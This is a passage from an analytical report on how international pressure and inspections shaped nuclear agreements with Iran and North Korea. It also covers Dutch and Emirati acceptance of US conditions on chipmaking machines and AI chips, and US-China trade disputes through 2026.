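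Inspectors applied the safeguards rules more narrowly than they were written. The model agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to safeguard all peaceful nuclear material in a country. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, however, former American inspectors said publicly that they could check only what Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* treats this view as a misconception that conflicts with the agreement's clear language. The IAEA could also request "special inspections" beyond the strategic points, but it had to consult the state first, and experts paid little attention to this power before 1990.

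Routine access to a few agreed points was sensible for West Germany, where Euratom also had inspectors and a free press might have exposed a secret bomb project. The same arrangement left far more room for concealment in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Better accounting would not have been enough there, because the government also planned to seize safeguarded material for a crash weapons programme, whether or not inspectors noticed. Only its defeat in the war prevented this.

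The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment for enriching uranium. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice, and can visit other places to resolve doubts about a state's declarations. They also take swabs, because traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal hidden work. A state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, but it must give them another way to answer their questions. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace the wider change in IAEA practice, from checking each facility separately to assessing a state's nuclear activities as a whole.

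No state has to accept the protocol, so it is least effective against a government determined to cheat. Iran and North Korea, which had both joined the treaty, later put the system under greater strain. Germany was as defensive in the talks on the protocol as it had been in the 1960s, but this time it was largely isolated.

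## Iran and North Korea under sanctions

Greece, Germany, the Soviet Union and West Germany all eventually signed. Iran and North Korea faced sanctions, which restrict trade and finance to change a government's behaviour. In 2015 Iran accepted closer inspection than West Germany ever had, and it kept to the agreement for more than three years. North Korea accepted a narrower deal in 1994, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and later tested nuclear weapons.

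The dispute with Iran was over uranium enrichment. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges can raise that share to the 3–5% that most power stations use, and the same machines can raise it further, to the roughly 90% suitable for a bomb. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran did not comply with most of the Council's demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023).

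### What sanctions did to Iran's oil trade

The United States and the European Union tightened their sanctions on Iranian oil in 2012. Crude exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million at the end of 2013, according to *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman, 2015), a report for the US Congress. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated in *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) that net oil income fell from $95 billion in 2011 to at most $69 billion in 2012. The true figure may have been much lower, because the estimate assumes that every buyer paid full price in hard currency. Oil provided 80% of Iran's export earnings and, according to EIA, 50–60% of government revenue. The economy shrank by about 5% in 2013.

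These losses are direct evidence of *d*, the cost of no agreement, but for some time they did not lead to one. In an earlier edition of the same report, *Iran Sanctions*, dated 31 May 2013, Katzman (2013) judged that the damage had not yet compelled Iran's leaders to compromise, and thought the pressure might even be easing as the economy adapted. Six months later Iran signed an interim deal.

### The American concession on enrichment

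American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman, whose ruler, Sultan Qaboos, was on good terms with both governments. Eizenstat's *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal* describes a first meeting in July 2012 that failed over enrichment. The Americans would let Iran import enriched uranium but not make its own. Foreign suppliers had cut Iran off after its 1979 revolution, and it did not want to depend on them again.

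In March 2013 William Burns, the American deputy secretary of state, went to Oman with instructions to accept limited enrichment if Iran took serious steps to show its programme was peaceful. The chief Iranian delegate took offence at American talk of carrots and sticks, saying "Iranians are not donkeys!", but the two sides had begun to discuss terms.

Washington had also run out of good alternatives. By the end of 2012 Iran had enough enriched uranium for six bombs if enriched further. President Obama believed that air strikes would delay the programme by three years at most and drive it underground. Burns (2015) later argued that nobody could "wish or bomb away" what Iranian engineers had learned. A commentary published by LSE (2015) argues that the likely failure of sanctions was a key reason for Obama's decision. Going without an agreement was getting worse for both sides, because Iran's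 programme was growing and the sanctions were hurting Iran.

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 on a promise to settle the nuclear dispute. His victory cannot explain why the talks began, because Ali Akbar Salehi, the foreign minister who had overseen them, told Al-Monitor (2015) that Rouhani learned of them only after the election. But Rouhani helped persuade the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, that without sanctions relief the country might see a return of the mass unrest of 2009. Khamenei said publicly that Iran was negotiating only to have sanctions lifted, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the 2015 deal. He had a political reason to describe Iran's aim so narrowly, since hardliners in Tehran suspected the Americans of seeking regime change.

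The effects of sanctions and of the concession letting Iran enrich uranium are hard to separate, but neither seems sufficient alone. Two years of pressure and a demand for zero enrichment had led to stalled talks. Without sanctions, permission to enrich would have given Iran little reason to accept limits or inspectors.

The secret talks moved quickly after the election. AP (2013) counted at least five meetings from March onwards, which Washington hid from its closest allies until September. The interim agreement followed on 24 November 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20%, dispose of its existing 20% stock, and let inspectors into its enrichment plants every day. It had asked for all $18 billion of its frozen oil revenue and received $4.2 billion, in monthly instalments of about $700 million. Most sanctions stayed in place, including a cap on crude exports of roughly a million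 barrels a day, so Iran still had a strong reason to negotiate a full agreement.

### The terms of the 2015 agreement

American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, to be at least a year so that other governments could respond. The deal limited both centrifuges and uranium stocks, and a rough calculation shows their combined effect. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb's worth of 90% uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. The permitted stock already contained about 950 units of work, which left 4,450. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.9 units a year, so the permitted 5,060 machines would have needed just under a year. Twice as many would have needed less than six months.

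The full text is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Its main obligations lasted for different periods.

| Obligation | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| A stock of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Daily access to the Natanz enrichment plant on request | 15 years |
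| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to fill the core vessel of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, and to apply the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection rules. Inspectors could use electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They could also track uranium from the mine and centrifuges from the workshop, so a secret plant would have needed its own hidden supply of both. Burns (2015), in *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran*, considered this monitoring of the whole supply chain an important precedent set by the interim deal.

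The IAEA might also suspect work at a place Iran had not declared, perhaps a military base. The agreement set a deadline for resolving such disputes:

1. The IAEA explained its concern and asked Iran for clarification. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it requested access and gave its reasons in writing.
2. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from that request to agree on access or on another way of settling the matter.
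3. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the agreement's eight participants had up to seven days to decide what Iran should do. Five votes were enough.
4. Iran had three more days to comply.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, enough to overrule Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. The Arms Control Association (2021) considered it highly unlikely that Iran could remove every trace of nuclear material so quickly. But not everything the agreement banned would leave such traces. For example, Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosives, and an operator can delete or move a program in minutes.

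The penalty for Iranian cheating was unusually strong. If a participant complained to the Security Council of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that would keep the old UN sanctions lifted. If it passed nothing, the sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore use its veto, which would normally have protected Iran, to restore them. This "snapback" was due to expire after ten years.

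The United States faced no comparable penalty. Iran had to dismantle equipment and concrete over a reactor core before receiving most of its sanctions relief, but an American president could reimpose the country's own sanctions by order. The Iranians had worried about this during the secret talks and asked whether Obama could promise relief that Congress might oppose. Burns told them the United States would keep the deal scrupulously.

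### How the agreement came apart

American officials regularly confirmed Iran's compliance from January 2016 to May 2019. Disputes still arose, including one in 2016, when Iran exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some nuclear reactors, and argued that the figure was only a guideline. The Joint Commission dealt with that dispute.

President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then listed 12 demands for a new deal, including an end to all uranium enrichment and to Iran's support for armed groups abroad, according to USIP's *Timeline*. On 5 November the Treasury restored the sanctions it had lifted and targeted more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships.

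In the model, Iran lost most of *b*, the inducement, but still bore *c* and *s* because it continued to limit its programme and admit inspectors. American sanctions had already returned, so the threat of them could no longer deter Iran from leaving. Iran nevertheless waited a year before exceeding the limits, and it later enriched uranium to 60%, according to the Washington Times (2026). The American departure had also left the Western members with four votes on the Joint Commission, one short of the five they needed to overrule Iran in a dispute over access.

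Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran then barred the IAEA from the bombed sites. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. On 19 September the Security Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the European Parliament's *International sanctions on Iran*. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions and the old ban on enrichment returned on 28 September. The mechanism worked as intended, but Iran no longer had a deal to return to.

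The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. A memorandum ended the war in June. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, in return for sanctions being waived but not ended. Within days the two sides disagreed over inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran would allow this only after a final agreement.

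Iran and the United States still had no final agreement in early December 2026. Trump had said on 12 November that the United States did not need one (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister had said two weeks earlier that he saw no need to meet the Americans "at this stage". The IAEA reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

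Bombing has probably raised the exposure cost *s*. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day Israel attacked. A government in that position may fear, much as Iraq did in the 1990s, that an accurate declaration will also give attackers a list of targets.

### North Korea keeps its weapons

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors soon found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

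The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, after a crisis in which Washington had considered air strikes. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors less suited to bomb-making by a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. The agreement was easier to sign because it postponed most of *s*. North Korea did not have to let inspectors determine how much plutonium it had already produced until much of the reactor project was complete.

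The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, longer than Iran's compliance. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, and in October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which it then denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003. It claimed that it had to give only one more day of the treaty's three months' notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The Security Council did not punish the withdrawal. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large centrifuge hall, which proved that it could enrich uranium by then but did not show what it had been doing in 2002.

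North Korea promised in September 2005 to abandon its nuclear weapons, then tested one on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. Negotiations resumed but broke down again in 2008, when North Korea refused to accept a written plan that included taking samples to check its declarations. The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, and by the end of 2017, after the sixth test, it had banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped oil imports.

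China accounted for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, so the strength of the sanctions depended mostly on Beijing. Chinese leaders disliked the tests but feared North Korea's collapse more, since it could send refugees into China and put an American ally on its border. They enforced the sanctions loosely for years, then became much stricter in 2017. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80% the following year.

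The sanctions did have some effect. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump refused because North Korea had other nuclear sites and would have kept its weapons. A year later North Korea closed its border to keep out Covid-19. Its trade with China fell by about 80% in 2020, and it made no new offer. A government that can impose such a loss on its own population has less reason to fear foreign sanctions that would cause a similar one.

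Concern for regime survival also raised *c* for North Korea. In 2016 its state media named Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi as rulers who were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. This was propaganda, but it fits the government's behaviour. In 2013 Iran was bargaining over weapons it had not built, and it could keep some of its centrifuges. After 2006, North Korea would have had to give up working bombs that its leadership regarded as protection.

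### How often sanctions succeed

The standard count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The book scores each case from one to four on how far the target gave way, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. A case is a success if the two scores multiply to at least nine, so a state that partly complied (3) under sanctions that mattered substantially (3) counts. The 1990 edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or 34%, and the 2007 edition found the same rate, with 70 in 204. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the aim was a modest change of policy, but only about 30% of the time when it was a major one.

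In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined 40 sanctions cases, out of 115, that had been counted as successes. He accepted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more credible reason for conceding. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the cases, the target had never made the concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. This left five successes in 115 cases, or about 4%.

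Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions helped. The choice of question affects how one judges the 2015 Iran deal. Under Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's method, it would probably count as a success, since Iran accepted strict nuclear limits after losing more than half its oil exports. Pape could object that the United States had also told the Iranians about a bomb able to reach their buried plant at Fordow, and had dropped its demand for zero enrichment. Elliott's question is more useful for judging what pressure can do to a government, because governments rarely apply one kind of pressure at a time.

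Both counts may miss many of the cases where pressure worked best. A government that expects to give way under sanctions has good reason to do so as soon as it is threatened, before it suffers any damage. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many American attempts at economic pressure ended at the threat stage, and that these won concessions more often than those that reached sanctions.

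Suppose 100 governments face a threat of sanctions and 40 give in. The other 60 are sanctioned, and 20 of those give in later. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 33%, although the pressure worked on 60 of the 100. But if another 50 governments ignored threats that nobody carried out, the true rate would be 60 out of 150, or 40%. Private threats leave few records, so nobody knows how many governments gave in before sanctions or ignored threats that were never carried out.

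### Why it misleads to study only the states that signed

A similar error arises when an analyst collects only agreements. Suppose eight of ten states that signed some treaty were under heavy pressure. This looks like strong evidence that pressure works, until the analyst checks the states that refused:

| | Signed | Refused | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pressure | 8 | 32 | 20% |
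| Little pressure | 2 | 8 | 20% |

Pressure was common in this invented example but made no difference, and anyone who looked only at the first column would have mistaken it for the cause. This is called selection bias, because the analyst's choice of cases shapes the conclusion.

North Korea is useful as a comparison because it refused under sanctions at least as severe as Iran's, but only partly. The two countries differ in their trade, politics and weapons, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Comparing Iran with itself over time keeps more of these things constant. Iran was under severe economic pressure in 2012, in 2013 and again after 2018. It reached an agreement when Washington was prepared to accept limited enrichment, and refused when Washington demanded zero enrichment. This comparison is also flawed, because by 2019 the United States had abandoned a deal that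 Iran was keeping.

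## The Netherlands and the Gulf states accept American conditions on AI chips

Iran could build its own centrifuges, so sanctions made its nuclear programme expensive but did not take away the machines. Nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without equipment from ASML, which relies on American parts. The United States has used this dependence to obtain commitments from its partners. The Dutch government has limited ASML's sales to China since 2019, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has accepted American security terms in its own data centres in return for chips.

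### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Lithography machines can print finer patterns when they use light with a shorter wavelength. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the "immersion" models sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the silicon. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips on immersion machines by printing the same layer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using EUV machines.

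ASML is the only supplier of those machines, but they contain American components, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. American law can apply to such foreign products in two ways.

Under one rule, a foreign product going to China normally needs an American licence if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value. If a €150 million machine contains €30 million of such components, their share is 20%, so the machine needs no licence under this rule. If the threshold fell to 10%, the same machine would need one.

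The other is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC is Taiwanese, but its factories used American tools. Washington widened the rule for China in October 2022, as Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) explains. A company that ignores the rule risks losing its American suppliers and customers.

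### A licence lapses, then an unpublished understanding

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government against the sale and that White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, and the government did not renew it.

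Washington had to persuade the Dutch to block the sale because it could not forbid the sale itself. According to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*, American parts made up less than 25% of the EUV machine, the threshold for American control, but American officials were considering lowering that threshold. The Dutch therefore had reason to think that refusing would only delay the restriction and leave the decision to Washington.

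On 27 January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States in Washington to restrict exports of some of their other chipmaking machines. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the three governments did not plan to announce the terms. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding". South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs* quotes Rutte's explanation for the silence, "This is such a sensitive topic".

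Six weeks later the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would require export licences for the most advanced immersion machines and some equipment for depositing thin layers on chips. Her letter, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), mentions neither China nor the United States. She cited national and international security and listed three aims: preventing unwanted uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons, avoiding strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. She preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

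The stated reasons were at least partly real. The cabinet had adopted its framework for chip technology on 18 December 2020, according to an earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. That was almost two years before the American rules of October 2022, but after the campaign over the EUV licence. Schreinemacher also acknowledged that talks with "international partners" had shown the need for the new measures.

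ASML had licences to ship some advanced DUV machines to China until the new Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024. It cancelled some of those shipments beforehand because American officials asked it to, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor, said in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the two countries were aligned on China. Most likely, the Dutch shared the worry about China, and Washington largely decided how soon they acted and how far they went.

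### What the controls cost ASML

ASML's sales to China rose steeply after the Netherlands agreed to restrict them.

| Year | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2bn | €2.9bn | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6bn | €7.3bn | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3bn | €10.2bn | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7bn | €10.8bn | 33% |

Chinese chipmakers bought the machines that were still allowed while they could, and ASML also filled orders it had been too busy to fill earlier. The figures leave out the EUV machines that ASML might have sold to China, but other customers wanted those too. So the cost of the obligation, *c* in the model, was low in the first years. This makes the Dutch decision weaker evidence of what pressure can achieve than it first appears, since moderate pressure can move a government that has little to lose.

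ASML expects China's share of its sales to drop to about 20% in 2026, partly because demand for AI chips has increased its sales elsewhere and pushed the total to record levels.

### Keeping the decision in The Hague

In October 2023 the United States abolished the 25% threshold for some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed American permission to export them. The American rule exempted machines from countries that controlled their export under their own law. In September 2024 the Dutch government added those models to its own list, and ASML went back to applying for licences in The Hague.

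The Americans repeated this method in December 2024, when they extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with suitable controls of their own. A month later the Dutch announced licensing for some measuring and inspection equipment. The Dutch government continued to tell the Tweede Kamer that its policy targeted no particular country and concerned only national security.

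The exemption worked as an inducement (*b*) because the restriction was coming either way, and by adopting the restriction itself, the Dutch government could at least decide individual cases. It could also tell its voters and Beijing that the policy was Dutch.

American demands then grew. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to curb ASML's DUV sales (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, which the company denied (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026).

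The largest demand is in the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in April. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explained the bill to parliament in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). Governments would have to refuse by default any application to export the listed equipment to China or to service machines that certain Chinese factories already own. If allies missed the deadline, the United States could impose the restrictions itself. Current Dutch rules restrict only some immersion machines, whereas the bill would ban all exports of them to China, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026).

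A ban on servicing would be the expensive part of the restrictions. More than 300 ASML machines are in use in China, and without maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be nearly €5 billion a year. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales alone would hurt them much less than a ban on servicing.

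The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go far too far (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reports that if the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). China has issued a decree, which Sjoerdsma (2026) described to parliament in June, that allows it to retaliate against foreigners who help enforce such laws.

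Sjoerdsma still says the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns. He objects to the cost and, above all, to an American law that would determine Dutch exports. The bill's supporters in Congress hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December.

### The Emirates choose a side

The Gulf states want to buy the chips themselves. Since 2023, American companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the US government has used those licences to ask for much more than payment.

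G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms, and American officials feared that advanced technology would leak through the company to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said publicly that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By early 2024 it had also sold its Chinese investments.

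Xiao's explanation is unusually direct evidence of *d*, the cost of no agreement. G42 believed it would lose American chips if it kept its Chinese suppliers, and it said so months before it had a deal to justify.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. According to press reports, the assurances require G42 to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London for a breach. Microsoft would then be using a contract to enforce promises that mattered mainly to the American government.

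President Trump announced a larger agreement in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 would build a five-gigawatt data centre campus, which would use roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and American companies would operate much of it. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting at home. Journalists reported a figure of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, but the official announcements gave no such figure.

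The Commerce Department did not issue the first licences under the new agreement until that autumn. The licences were for American companies operating in the UAE and, according to press accounts, came only after the Emiratis had made firm investment plans. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements.

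Nobody outside the governments and companies can judge how strict those requirements are, because American law keeps the details of export licences confidential and much else about these arrangements is also secret.

| Arrangement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, 2023 | The licensing rules that followed | What the three governments agreed |
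| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | The investment, the board seat, the existence of assurances | The text of the assurances |
| Campus in Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Its size, the American role, the promise to invest | Any agreed number of chips |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, 2025 | The maximum number of chips | The security and reporting terms |

The exposure cost *s* is therefore hard to estimate. Regular reports on who uses the chips would reveal a moderate amount about Emirati customers, but visits by American officials would reveal much more.

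The exit cost *x* is easier to reason about. Chips lose most of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so a data centre needs new deliveries, each of which requires a licence. The euro area similarly paid out Greece's loans in stages. The United States can punish a breach by refusing the next shipment, without taking back any chips. That leverage lasts only as long as no other supplier offers chips of similar quality.

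### The San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025 the United States and a group of partners founded Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Qatar and the UAE soon joined as its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank. By mid-2026 it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics called it unfocused and non-binding.

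Ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree on what counts as a sensitive technology, including goods, software and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage. They also agree on what counts as critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms. They propose five working groups and call for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies.

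The declaration on AI supply-chain security binds its signatories to very little. It imposes no trade bans and no treaty-like legal duties, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no joint export regime. The report also says that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared the rules were too broad.

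Money might make the accord more binding, because governments that left could lose it. The State Department has announced $250 million for a Pax Silica fund and up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent.

In the model, *c*, *s* and *x* are all close to zero, so we can infer almost nothing about pressure from the signing. The Dutch licensing rules and the Emirati licence terms are far stronger commitments, and neither depends on the declaration. The declaration might matter later if the working groups produce a shared control list, because a member would then have to explain why it rejected rules that follow from definitions it had accepted.

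### Unequal partners and a third country

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". The article is polemical, but it reflects a serious objection to using any of these agreements as a precedent. They are deals between a strong state and weaker ones, meant to hold back another country. The Netherlands restricted sales to Chinese factories but can build as much AI as it likes. The UAE gave up Chinese suppliers and gained an AI industry. Neither accepted anything like the limits on training its own models that Washington and Beijing would have to accept.

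The difference in power matters as much as the difference in subject. American AI companies also depend on ASML, so the Dutch could in principle threaten to withhold EUV machines from American suppliers. They have not, and the threat would be strange from a country that relies on the United States for its defence and for parts of the machines. The two countries depend on each other, but the Dutch are in the weaker position. No country has comparable power over the United States, and China is in a stronger position than the Netherlands or the Gulf states.

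The objection is less convincing for the Gulf licences, under which a government has let a foreign state set security and reporting conditions on computing inside its own territory. A verification agreement would require something close to this. The licences show that operators can run a large data centre under such conditions, and that a steady supply of chips can persuade a government to accept them. But the UAE receives no reports about American data centres in return. In the 1960s West Germany demanded that American civilian plants accept the same inspections as its own, and China would surely ask for at least as much.

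The Dutch government accepted controls that it could enact under its own law and present as its own policy, but it resisted when the US Congress proposed to decide for it. Great powers are likely to object to this more strongly than the Netherlands did, so they may find an agreement easier to accept if it consists of parallel national rules rather than rules that one country writes and enforces.

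The MATCH Act could also provide better evidence about pressure than the 2023 understanding did. Dutch ministers kept quiet about their reasons in 2023, but this time they have stated their objections on record before the deadline. If the bill passes and the Dutch comply within the 150 days, the threat will be by far the best explanation for their compliance.

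## The United States and China since 2025: chips, rare earths and AI talks

In 2025 China used its control of rare earth metals against Washington, something the Netherlands has never done with its control of ASML's machines. Three weeks after China's broadest threat, the United States agreed to suspend one of its own export controls. The two governments have since kept a truce over tariffs, chips and minerals. They also discussed AI around three presidential meetings in 2026, but agreed to far less on it.

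Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in car motors, disk drives and missiles. They are fairly common in the ground, but refining them is difficult and dirty, and China does about 90% of it. China wants American chips and chip technology that it cannot yet match. Each country can therefore seriously harm the other, an option that the Dutch could not risk using and the Emiratis did not have.

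### Tariffs and magnets in 2025

Trump added 20 percentage points to tariffs on Chinese goods in February and March 2025, blaming China for the chemicals used to make the opioid fentanyl. On 2 April he announced another 34 points. Two days later China matched that increase and began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Within another week the new American tariffs had reached 145% and the Chinese ones 125%.

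When tariffs stop trade, companies can often rely on stockpiles for a while, but many carmakers had few magnets in reserve. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets. The disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). These shortages are good evidence of *d*, the cost of no agreement, because they came before any deal.

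In Geneva on 12 May, the United States cut its new tariffs to 30% and China cut its own to 10%, both for 90 days. American officials then complained that China was still slow to license magnet exports, and they restricted sales to China of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts. At talks in London in June, China promised to issue licences faster and the United States agreed to lift those restrictions.

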